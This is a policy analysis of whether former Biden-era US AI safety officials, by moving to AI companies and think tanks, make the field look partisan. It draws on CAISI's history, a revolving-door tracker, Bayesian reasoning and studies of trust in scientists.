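# Does AI safety expertise look partisan when officials leave for opposition-aligned organizations?

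## The offices, the officials and the question

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Most of the US federal government's work on it began under President Joe Biden, and many of the officials involved left after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Some joined opposition-aligned organizations, which observers associate with the party out of power because of their staff, donors or positions, though the organizations may dispute this. Some also joined groups that take money from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that funds much of the field.

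Moves like these are common in Washington, where think tanks have long employed officials from whichever party lost the last election. But they pose a greater risk to AI safety than to most subjects, because the field is young, few people have the technical skill to test an advanced model, and the offices those people built have little legal protection. If those people come to look aligned with one party, the other party has a reason to distrust the offices they ran, and perhaps AI safety itself.

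### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, started in early 2024. Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), and worked with similar bodies abroad. Kelly left in February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration. By then, Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the administration had not said what it wanted from the institute.

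At the end of May 2025 the plan was to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and keep its responsibilities largely the same, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's statement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), included a complaint about censorship and regulation. But the week before, Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony that companies needed somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, adding "we're not going to regulate it", a remark quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

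Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the new name as a continuation of the core mission and credited bipartisan support for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, saw a shift of emphasis away from safety. The center's official duties partly support both views. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also lists looking for backdoors in foreign systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

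The long name on that page is the office's third name. By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office again to match Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Most of the events and arguments took place while the office was called CAISI, so that name is clearer for the whole period since June 2025.

CAISI has a small budget for its task. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put that at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings CAISI's total for the year to about $15 million. By that count, the British budget is almost six times as large.

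It has also changed leaders repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and resigned in July after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also served as acting head since then.

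In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes growing concern at the time that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI did not stop publishing entirely, though press accounts often say it did. It published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the British institute in July, and its website has an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, published after the June instruction. In late November the center released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model. But the published assessments are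 thinner than before. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI no longer published what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The latest change concerns who CAISI's staff report to. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. A month later two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings. Others think closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

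Some of this may be one party punishing the other party's creation, but there are other explanations. Gizmodo's summary describes a turf fight inside the administration, in which some officials thought the new executive order gave CAISI's work to another group. A government of either party might also cite the need to keep dangerous capabilities secret. Transformer describes CAISI as "sidelined" but not under threat, since its staff still test models and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, remains its head of AI safety. But the staff have no power to make companies or other agencies act on their results.

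Members of both parties in Congress have supported the center. In May 2025, before the first renaming, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China jointly urged Commerce to widen the institute's duties, according to ANI's *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat*. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law, with an authorization of $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same month, Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter in which the North Carolina Republican praised CAISI's "informed experts" and asked the White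 House to let them publish (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He cited competition with China and the needs of American industry. It is unclear whether Republicans would defend the same work under the name "safety."

### What a departure means

An official's exit says different things depending on how the official came to be there.

An administration chooses its political appointees, and the president fills roughly 4,000 such posts. Appointees normally leave with the administration, so a departure in January of an inauguration year reveals almost nothing about how the new government regards the appointee's field. Observers would already expect a Biden appointee to have ties to Democrats, so they can learn more only from the appointee's next job.

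Career officials are civil servants who are hired on merit and expected to serve either party. Most have legal protection against dismissal without cause. So when one leaves soon after a change of government, people look for a reason, such as pressure, a reorganization, a better salary or a protest. If that person then joins an opposition-aligned organization, a suspicious observer may decide that the official was never neutral. Political appointees who make the same move don't run this risk, because they have no reputation for neutrality.

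Probationary staff are career officials too, but without most of the protection. *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank, explains that the term covers newly hired civil servants, people who have transferred between agencies and sometimes people who have just been promoted to management. The term misleads people because it has nothing to do with poor performance. On Trump's first day in office, the government's personnel agency suggested that departments consider firing probationary employees. Virtually all of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the office was barely a year old, so a cost-cutting measure with no stated connection to AI could have emptied it. The mass firing never reached the institute, but the episode shows that a loss of AI staff doesn't always reflect a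 judgment on AI safety, since new offices have more employees who are easy to fire.

Some staff are on temporary loan. Federal law lets universities, state governments and some nonprofits lend staff to an agency, usually for up to two years with a possible extension, and agencies also lend staff to one another. When the loan ends, the person returns to their original employer. On a list of departures, this looks like a move to an outside organization, even though the person worked there before joining the government. Critics can still question whose interests the borrowed expert served while in office.

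Trump's own administration picked both Burns and Fall, the CAISI leaders who left in 2026. Their exits therefore differ from the departure of Biden's people, but a simple count of turnover combines the two groups.

### Effective altruism and Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers and students at Oxford, and its early giving went mainly to global health. Part of the movement came to believe that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and its donors began funding research and policy work on that risk years before most governments showed interest.

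The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds so much of the field that avoiding its grants takes some effort. Transformer, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder, which a reader may want to consider when reading its sympathetic account of CAISI. Working for a grantee does not make someone an effective altruist, and effective altruists do not all vote the same way. But some donors who fund AI safety also give to political campaigns, and outsiders who trace the funding will not always distinguish the philanthropy from the politics.

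### Partisan coding

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a subject, an office or a group of experts as belonging to one party, whatever its members believe. It depends on what the audience infers, so lifelong independents can acquire a party label if enough people assume they favor that party, and committed partisans can avoid one if nobody looks into their politics.

If an official is seen as partisan, the harm falls mostly on that person, who becomes hard to appoint under the other party. The government can find someone else. If an office is seen as partisan, its budget, legal mandate and staff are all at risk, including staff who have little to do with politics. The damage is widest when AI safety itself is seen as partisan, because legislators in one party then have a reason to oppose a measure before they know who wrote it or which agency would carry it out.

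The offices, the officials and the question can each look partisan without the others doing so. The administration removed Burns but kept the office. It took "safety" out of the office's name, and in May 2026 NIST also took the word out of the name of the institute's industry consortium, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). But tests for biological and cyber risk remain among the center's duties. Any claim that former officials' career choices have "politicized AI safety" therefore needs to specify whether the offices, the officials or the question now looks partisan, and to whom.

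### Two claims about the moves

There are two plausible views of what follows if many former officials join a few organizations with a recognizable political lean.

The stigma claim is that these moves do harm when they cluster. One official's new job is a private choice, but a dozen officials at the same few organizations look like a faction. Observers infer a common allegiance, opponents of the work collect the employment records as evidence, and people come to suspect the office as well as the officials who ran it. A friendly government could still rebuild the office later, but it would have to use its own party's votes, and the next hostile government would dismantle the office again. On this view, the moves threaten bipartisan restoration, which means rebuilding an office with enough support in both parties that it survives the next change of government.

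The reserve claim is that former officials who cluster in the same organization remain a team that government can rehire. Officials who scatter to companies and universities lose touch with one another and with how agencies work, and some acquire shares or contracts that make it awkward to return. An organization that hires several of them keeps them working together on the same problems, near the offices they left. A friendly government can then rehire them quickly, whether or not their old office still exists. Supporters of this view can add that a hostile administration was never going to employ these experts, so the partisan label does little harm.

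The stigma claim is persuasive if the officials would otherwise have taken politically neutral jobs. But for people who can test frontier models, the most likely alternative is often an AI company, and the removal of Burns suggests that having worked at one can also count against them.

Evidence could count against either claim. If the stigma claim is right, hostility should come after the moves, and critics should cite the new employers when they attack the office. An attack that mentions only Biden, or only a job someone held before entering government, suggests that the office was labeled partisan before the moves. Republican support for the center should also weaken as more officials move. Early evidence counts against this prediction, since the unanimous committee vote came 17 months after the change of government. But that vote was on a modest sum and carried little political risk,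 so a contested vote on the House floor or a fight over a large sum would be a better test. Past cases could also test the claim. If it is right, offices whose former staff spread across both parties' organizations should have lasted longer than offices whose staff went to one side.

If the reserve claim is right, the former officials should still be working on policy and in touch with one another when the next friendly government takes office. That government should hire a noticeable number of people from these organizations and fill its AI posts faster than posts in fields where departing officials had no such organizations to join. Officials who went to think tanks should return at a higher rate than those who went to industry. If most of the former officials have moved to companies by January 2029, the earliest a new president is due to take office, there will be no reserve to call on.

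Both claims could be true, because they concern different times. The speed of rehiring will be clear within months of the next friendly government taking office, but the strength of the restoration will be clear only when that government loses power. A team could be rehired within weeks, and its office could still close after four years.

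## Where Biden-era AI officials went

Both claims assume that safety officials left government together and settled at a few organizations close to the Democrats. The evidence supports only part of this. Many senior Biden-era officials now work in AI, and they do cluster, but the easiest clusters to document are at AI companies, which hire from both parties. Moves to think tanks and nonprofits are much harder to count.

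### The Revolving Door Project's tracker

The main count is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which the progressive watchdog group first published that August. It lists more than 100 former senior officials who have joined the AI industry. The group's companion newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 people at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir, a software company with large defense and immigration contracts. It names only two of the three at Palantir. The four firms account for 48 people, so more than half of the officials on the list went elsewhere in the industry.

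The group's staff searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and who now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority by job title and the scope of the work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. To qualify, a company had to depend heavily on AI rather than just use it. But the definition still includes chip makers, defense contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups, so a former official at an investment firm counts the same as one at OpenAI.

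This method suits the group's purpose, which is to expose the industry's influence and argue that a future Democratic administration should keep such people out of senior posts. But it can't show where Biden's officials went as a whole, because the staff searched only in industry and so left out anyone who went to a think tank, a university or a state agency.

The tracker also doesn't give the number of senior officials who served under Biden, so its count can't be turned into a share. One hundred people would equal 2.5% of the roughly 4,000 posts that a president fills, but that figure gives only a sense of scale. The method allows for career officials as well as appointees, many of the 4,000 posts are too junior to qualify, and more than one person held some posts during the four years. The published method doesn't set a date of departure, so people who left before the 2024 election may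 count too.

A more important limit for AI safety is that the tracker covers officials who went into AI whether or not they had worked on AI in government, so its total of 100 is not a count of departing safety officials. The newsletter names 13 of them and does not link any of them to the AI Safety Institute. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, now at OpenAI, came from the Commerce Department office that funds chip manufacturing. Katrina Mulligan and Sasha Baker, also at OpenAI, had held senior defense posts. All three people named at Meta had worked at the State Department.

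The Revolving Door Project accepts that some career officials wanted to stay and that the Trump administration's attacks on the civil service may have pushed them out, but argues that well-qualified people could have found jobs outside AI. That argument is reasonable for lawyers and diplomats but weaker for people whose main skill is testing advanced models.

### Individual moves

Individual careers are better evidence about the people who worked on AI safety and AI policy, but too few are well documented to calculate percentages.

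Elizabeth Kelly is the closest match to the premise. She joined Anthropic the month after leaving the AI Safety Institute and became its head of "beneficial deployments", according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. The article describes her only as a former White House economic adviser and never mentions the institute. It also lists two other former senior officials at Anthropic. Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, and Ben Buchanan had been Biden's special adviser on AI. Buchanan is an adviser at Anthropic too, which may not be a full-time job.

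The Revolving Door Project also names Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, and Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the institute as Commerce Secretary. Raimondo now co-leads RAISE US, a nonprofit that promotes retraining for workers whose jobs AI may displace. The watchdog classifies RAISE US as an industry-backed group, and OpenAI and Anthropic are partners. But RAISE US also works with Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, so it is a poor example of an opposition-aligned organization.

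The institute's technical staff are harder to follow because their job changes seldom make the news, but Paul Christiano is an exception. He joined the institute in 2024, when he gave up a seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and he stayed after Trump took office. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which oversees the company. Transformer describes him as CAISI's head of AI safety, but Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he has left the center. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department and will stay out of government work that involves OpenAI, including tests of its models. Since he left CAISI well into Trump's term and still advises the government, he doesn't seem to have left to escape a hostile administration.

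OpenAI also hired a former Trump official, Dean Ball, who had been a senior AI adviser in the White House and a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan. He joined in July 2026 to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). The team studies the risks of advanced models, their effect on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments.

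| Official | Government post | Type of appointment | New role | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, AI Safety Institute | White House political staff before the institute | Head of beneficial deployments, Anthropic | March 2025 | The Daily Beast |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator, National Security Council | Political appointee | Staff, Anthropic | 2025 | The Daily Beast |
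| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | Political appointee | Adviser, Anthropic | 2025 | The Daily Beast |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts, Homeland Security | Not stated | Head of federal civilian work, Anthropic | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Gina Raimondo | Commerce Secretary | Political appointee | Co-leader, RAISE US | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, CAISI | Technical staff under both presidents | Board member, OpenAI's nonprofit | September 2026 | Financial News |
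| Dean Ball (Trump White House) | Senior AI adviser, Office of Science and Technology Policy | White House political staff | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | July 2026 | Dina |

Four of the six Biden-era officials in the table went to Anthropic, but this apparent clustering comes from an unrepresentative sample. The reporters and the watchdog group were looking at AI companies, and someone who takes a university post or joins a small nonprofit attracts much less coverage, so the table can't show that few people made such moves. It does show that the two who worked at the institute itself, Kelly and Christiano, went to rival companies a year and a half apart.

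### How the destinations relate to a party

Nobody in the table took a job with a campaign or a party body, such as the Democratic National Committee, which would have been an open declaration of loyalty.

Some think tanks have clear party ties, such as the Center for American Progress with Democrats and the Heritage Foundation with Republicans. They don't run candidates, but they draft policy for their party's next administration. When their party is out of power, they are the clearest examples of opposition-aligned organizations. Nobody in the table went to one of these either, though the table's sources did not cover moves to them.

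Nonpartisan groups with effective altruist funding are harder to place. They don't support a party, and their link to the Democrats, if any, is usually a donor such as Dustin Moskovitz, who also gives to Democratic causes. Jason Matheny, for example, has led two of them. He was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, held senior posts in Biden's White House, and left in mid-2022 to run RAND, a nonpartisan research organization that has taken money from Coefficient Giving. He left more than two years before Trump returned to office, so a change of government can't explain the move.

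Universities generally have the weakest ties to a party. But they can overlap with the EA-funded groups, as the Georgetown center does, because a professor's salary may come from a donor whom critics already regard as partisan.

AI companies are the hardest destination to place by party, because they need influence with whoever is in power. The Daily Beast calls Anthropic the Democrats' AI company and puts OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the Republican side. But OpenAI has hired more of Biden's officials than Anthropic, by the Revolving Door Project's count. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board in February 2026, and Rishi Sunak, a former Conservative prime minister of Britain, advises the company. It uses lobbying firms with ties to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight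 from Trump’s first term*. Anthropic gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association in May 2026.

The same hires can therefore attract opposite complaints. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited them as evidence of Anthropic's ties to Biden in a post that MRC Free Speech America (2026) quoted. The Revolving Door Project objects to industry influence under either party and keeps a separate tracker of the people behind Trump's AI policy.

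### Why the moves cluster

Officials can end up at the same few employers without planning to, and the simplest explanation is that those employers were hiring. AI companies were expanding in Washington just as Biden's officials were looking for jobs. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $360,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million in the same quarter a year later. OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to $1 million. Bloomberg Government put lobbyists' total income from AI work at almost $130 million in one year.

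AI companies wanted more than lobbyists. Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI enlarged its policy team as both parties pushed to regulate AI across the country. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies have also recruited from US intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies. These companies value people who know how the Pentagon buys software or how a hostile state steals secrets, whatever their politics.

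Professional networks also affect where officials go next. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny used a little-known law to bring staff into Biden's White House. Like Matheny, the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was also a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest. People who enter government through a small network are likely to hear about their next job through it too. But friendship doesn't determine where they go. Christiano once lived with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and later joined the board of Anthropic's main rival.

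Shared beliefs may explain that choice better. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it acted well. This belief is not a party position, and it gives anyone who holds it a strong reason to work at one of the few organizations that build or oversee the most advanced models.

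The tracker offers some evidence on these explanations, and employer demand seems to account for much of the overall pattern. Diplomats went to Meta, and defense and homeland security officials went to Palantir. If networks and shared beliefs about AI risk were the main cause, the clusters should consist mainly of people from the AI safety world. Those factors probably matter more for the small number of safety specialists.

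### How much turnover an election causes

Some of these people would have left whoever won in 2024. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) estimates how much a new president adds to normal turnover among career officials. It uses the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and excludes political appointees and the military departments. It counts people as leaving in the last year they appear in the records. It then compares the first year of each new administration with other years, adjusting for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

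The increase in departures was mostly among senior executives. In the Senior Executive Service, a corps of about 7,000 career managers who work closely with political appointees, the annual departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. The rate rose by only 0.2 percentage points among supervisors more broadly. It fell by 0.4 points among specialists and middle managers in the grades just below the executives, perhaps because departures above them opened up promotions.

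Politics affected departures more where an agency's mission clashed with the president's views. Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings of whether agencies were liberal, conservative or neither, and found that a clash had the largest effect in the first three years of an administration. They estimated that about 20% of senior executives would leave over three years if the president stayed the same, there was no clash and the agency was a presidential priority. The estimate rose to about 26% with a new president, a clash and a low priority. Even in these conditions, the worst they modeled, roughly 20 of every 26 departures would have happened anyway.

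If AI offices followed this pattern, a change of president would drive out a few senior managers and hardly any technical staff. A large loss of model testers would need another explanation, such as better offers from industry or the threat to probationary employees. Bolton and colleagues found some evidence that federal employees leave for outside jobs, since they left less often when local unemployment was high.

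But their data end in 2011, long before the 2025 civil service cuts, and such a new office may not behave like an established agency. Their estimates are therefore a better guide to an ordinary transition than to this one. The records also stop when a person leaves government, so they can't show whether people who left after an election were more likely to choose partisan employers.

### The party balance of career officials

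A group of former officials could also be mostly Democratic even if nobody hired them for their politics. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. About half of career officials were Democrats, a quarter to a third were Republicans, and the rest were independents, according to Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically* (2021), which summarizes an earlier version of the research. At those proportions, a dozen career officials picked at random would include about six Democrats and three or four Republicans.

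The partisan balance among career officials barely changed in 22 years, whichever party held the White House. But among political appointees, the number of Democrats rose by 152% when Democrats took over from Republicans, and the number of Republicans rose by 504% when power went the other way. Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan came from the White House, where a Democratic background was normal. The career figures are a better starting point for judging the institute's technical staff.

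These figures are only a starting point. Democrats were especially common in senior posts, partly because they were 8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to hold a postgraduate degree. An office of technical specialists might therefore lean further toward Democrats than the government as a whole, even if it hired purely on merit. The party labels are also imperfect, because some states don't record party affiliation and the company that supplied the voter file used machine learning to guess it. And registering with a party doesn't show that someone lets politics affect their work.

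Spenkuch and colleagues followed the same procurement officers under presidents of both parties and found that cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% larger when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. The effect is small, since a contract written for $100 typically ended up costing $112, and about $113 when their parties differed. The researchers suspected lower morale, because officials in surveys were more motivated when they shared the administration's politics. The finding applies to officials of both parties, and managing contracts is very different from testing AI models. But it gives an administration some reason to care about its experts' politics, even when those experts have no intention of resisting it.

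## How observers read politics into an expert's employer

Outsiders rarely know how a former official votes, but they can usually find out where the official works now, because employers announce senior hires and most people list their jobs on professional profiles. An employer's political reputation therefore becomes a clue to its employees' politics. A legislator or White House aide who uses this clue has to judge whether the job reveals party loyalty, and then whether that loyalty makes the expert's advice less reliable. Probability theory can show how much a job ought to count as evidence of loyalty, but finding out how people actually react requires experiments, and most of those so far have used political signals much clearer than a job.

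### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are made up to show the reasoning, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a group of former officials acts from party loyalty. The observer expects loyal experts to join an opposition-aligned organization 80% of the time, and other experts to join one 50% of the time, since these organizations also offer interesting work and a salary.

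Now one of the experts joins such an organization. The move is 1.6 times as likely if the group is loyal as if it isn't (80% divided by 50%). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from new evidence, multiplies the observer's odds by that ratio. The observer's initial 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, which rise to 0.4, a probability of about 29%. So one move should make the observer only a little more suspicious.

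If five experts make the same kind of move independently, the observer multiplies by 1.6 five times:

0.25 × 1.6⁵ ≈ 2.62, and 2.62 ÷ 3.62 ≈ 72%

The observer's estimate that the group is partisan passes 50% at the third move, even though none of the five experts has said anything political and each had an ordinary reason to take the job.

A move elsewhere is stronger evidence against loyalty than a move to an aligned organization is for it. Loyal experts would go elsewhere only 20% of the time and other experts 50% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 0.4. If a sixth expert joins a university with no party ties, the estimate falls from 72% to about 51%. That move cancels out roughly two moves to aligned organizations.

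An incomplete record can therefore badly mislead people. Suppose ten experts left government, five for opposition-aligned organizations and five for other employers. The observer expected an even split from experts with no party loyalty, so the full record should lower the estimate from 20% to about 3%. But a critic who publishes only the first five names will raise readers' estimate to 72%, even though every name on the list is accurate. The Revolving Door Project's tracker has a similar gap, because it covers only moves into the AI industry.

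Observers also start with different estimates of how likely party loyalty is. Someone who starts at 50% would reach 91% after five independent moves, while someone who starts at 5% would reach only 36%. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same facts, but they would disagree about whether the group is probably partisan.

### When one cause explains several moves

The 72% figure depends on the five experts having chosen independently, and colleagues who leave the same office often don't. One organization may hire the whole team, or four people may follow a manager they trust. In that case the first move determines the other four, so the observer should count all five as one piece of evidence, and the estimate should be 29%.

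Observers who miss the shared cause will arrive at 72% instead, because they count five departures as five separate pieces of evidence. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. It is easy to make with a group departure because the shared cause is usually harder to see than the people leaving. Professional profiles won't show that one grant paid for all five posts, or that a former boss made a phone call.

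An observer can avoid most of the error without being certain of the shared cause. Giving it a 10% chance lowers the estimate from 72% to about 55%, and a 50% chance lowers it to about 35%. The drop is steep because five experts with no party loyalty, choosing independently, would all make the same choice only about 3% of the time, and a shared cause makes that result far more likely. A cautious observer who sees a whole team move together should therefore suspect a shared cause as well as shared politics.

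The observer learns nothing from the moves if only opposition-aligned organizations are hiring. Experts with and without party loyalty then go to the same places, so the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. Real job markets are usually less extreme. If experts without party loyalty would go to these organizations 70% of the time, because most of the openings are there, five independent moves raise the estimate to about 33%.

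| What the observer learns | Estimated chance of party loyalty |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One expert joins an opposition-aligned organization | 29% |
| Five join independently | 72% |
| Five join independently and one goes elsewhere | 51% |
| Five join independently and five go elsewhere | 3% |
| Five join for one shared reason | 29% |
| Five join when nobody else is hiring | 20% |

A hostile government can increase the number of experts who join its opponents by cutting the public posts and research grants that would otherwise have supported them. Their moves are then weaker evidence of their loyalties, but observers who don't know how few other jobs there were will treat them as stronger evidence. For Biden's AI officials, a likely shared cause of their moves is the hiring boom at AI companies, which have ties to both parties.

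### Endorsing a candidate

An expert institution sends its clearest political signal when it tells people how to vote, as the scientific journal *Nature* did when it endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how Americans react when they learn about the endorsement.

The experiment ran online in July and August 2021 with 4,260 participants. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups also read that *Nature* was one of the world's most prestigious journals. Everyone then answered questions about how much they trusted *Nature*, and Zhang compared the answers of the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

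Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) These are large effects. In the group that read about the design, Trump supporters trusted the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations less than Biden supporters did, and the endorsement made that gap about three and a half times as wide. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose a little, by 0.11 standard deviations, but their trust in its impartiality did not measurably rise. The endorsement didn't noticeably change anyone's view of the candidates.

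The loss of trust also affected what people chose to read. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters who weren't told about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s articles. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who were told.

How far the damage spread beyond the journal matters more for AI safety. Trump supporters' trust in the knowledge of American scientists in general fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and trust in their impartiality fell by 0.16, about 15% and 25% of the losses for *Nature*. Zhang warns that a less famous institution might not affect a whole profession's reputation in this way. Belief in human-caused climate change didn't change measurably, although participants also read a quotation on the subject attributed to the journal.

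So the endorser suffered most, its profession suffered somewhat, and people's views on a scientific question barely changed. But Trump and Biden supporters were already about one standard deviation apart on climate change, and a single news item was unlikely to move them. Opinion might shift more easily on a question that hasn't yet divided the parties. AI may be one, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in 2025 that Americans had not yet politicized it.

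Zhang had also asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure there had been one. This fits the calculation above, because news that people already expect gives them little reason to change their minds. It is harder to explain if the message only put people in a partisan mood. If the same holds for jobs, career officials do have more trust to lose than political appointees.

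The experiment measured reactions only right after people read the message, so the loss of trust may have faded within days. It also can't show how much damage the real endorsement did, since many Americans never heard about it. But a separate study, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found that journals' endorsements of Biden reduced trust in science, mostly among conservatives. People who lost trust said they were less likely to follow scientists' advice, such as wearing masks.

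Experts who stay out of elections can sometimes persuade both sides, even on a divisive subject. *Endorsements vs. information* reports an October 2020 experiment on whether people planned to take a Covid vaccine. Trump's endorsement of the vaccine lowered the share who intended to take it by 9 percentage points and divided people by party. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a career official who had advised presidents of both parties, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no measurable difference between Democrats and Republicans. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's canceled out the drop and the partisan division caused by Trump's.

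### Arguing for a policy

Advocating for a policy seems to harm experts' credibility much less. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. They showed each participant a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts, according to *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*.

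The sample of 1,235 Americans was nationally representative. Wilson lost no credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act on climate change, or recommended one specific policy, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. He lost credibility only when he called for new nuclear power plants. The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to take positions. Simon Donner, a scientist who wrote a commentary on the study, welcomed the result but warned colleagues to consider the repercussions before speaking, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher.

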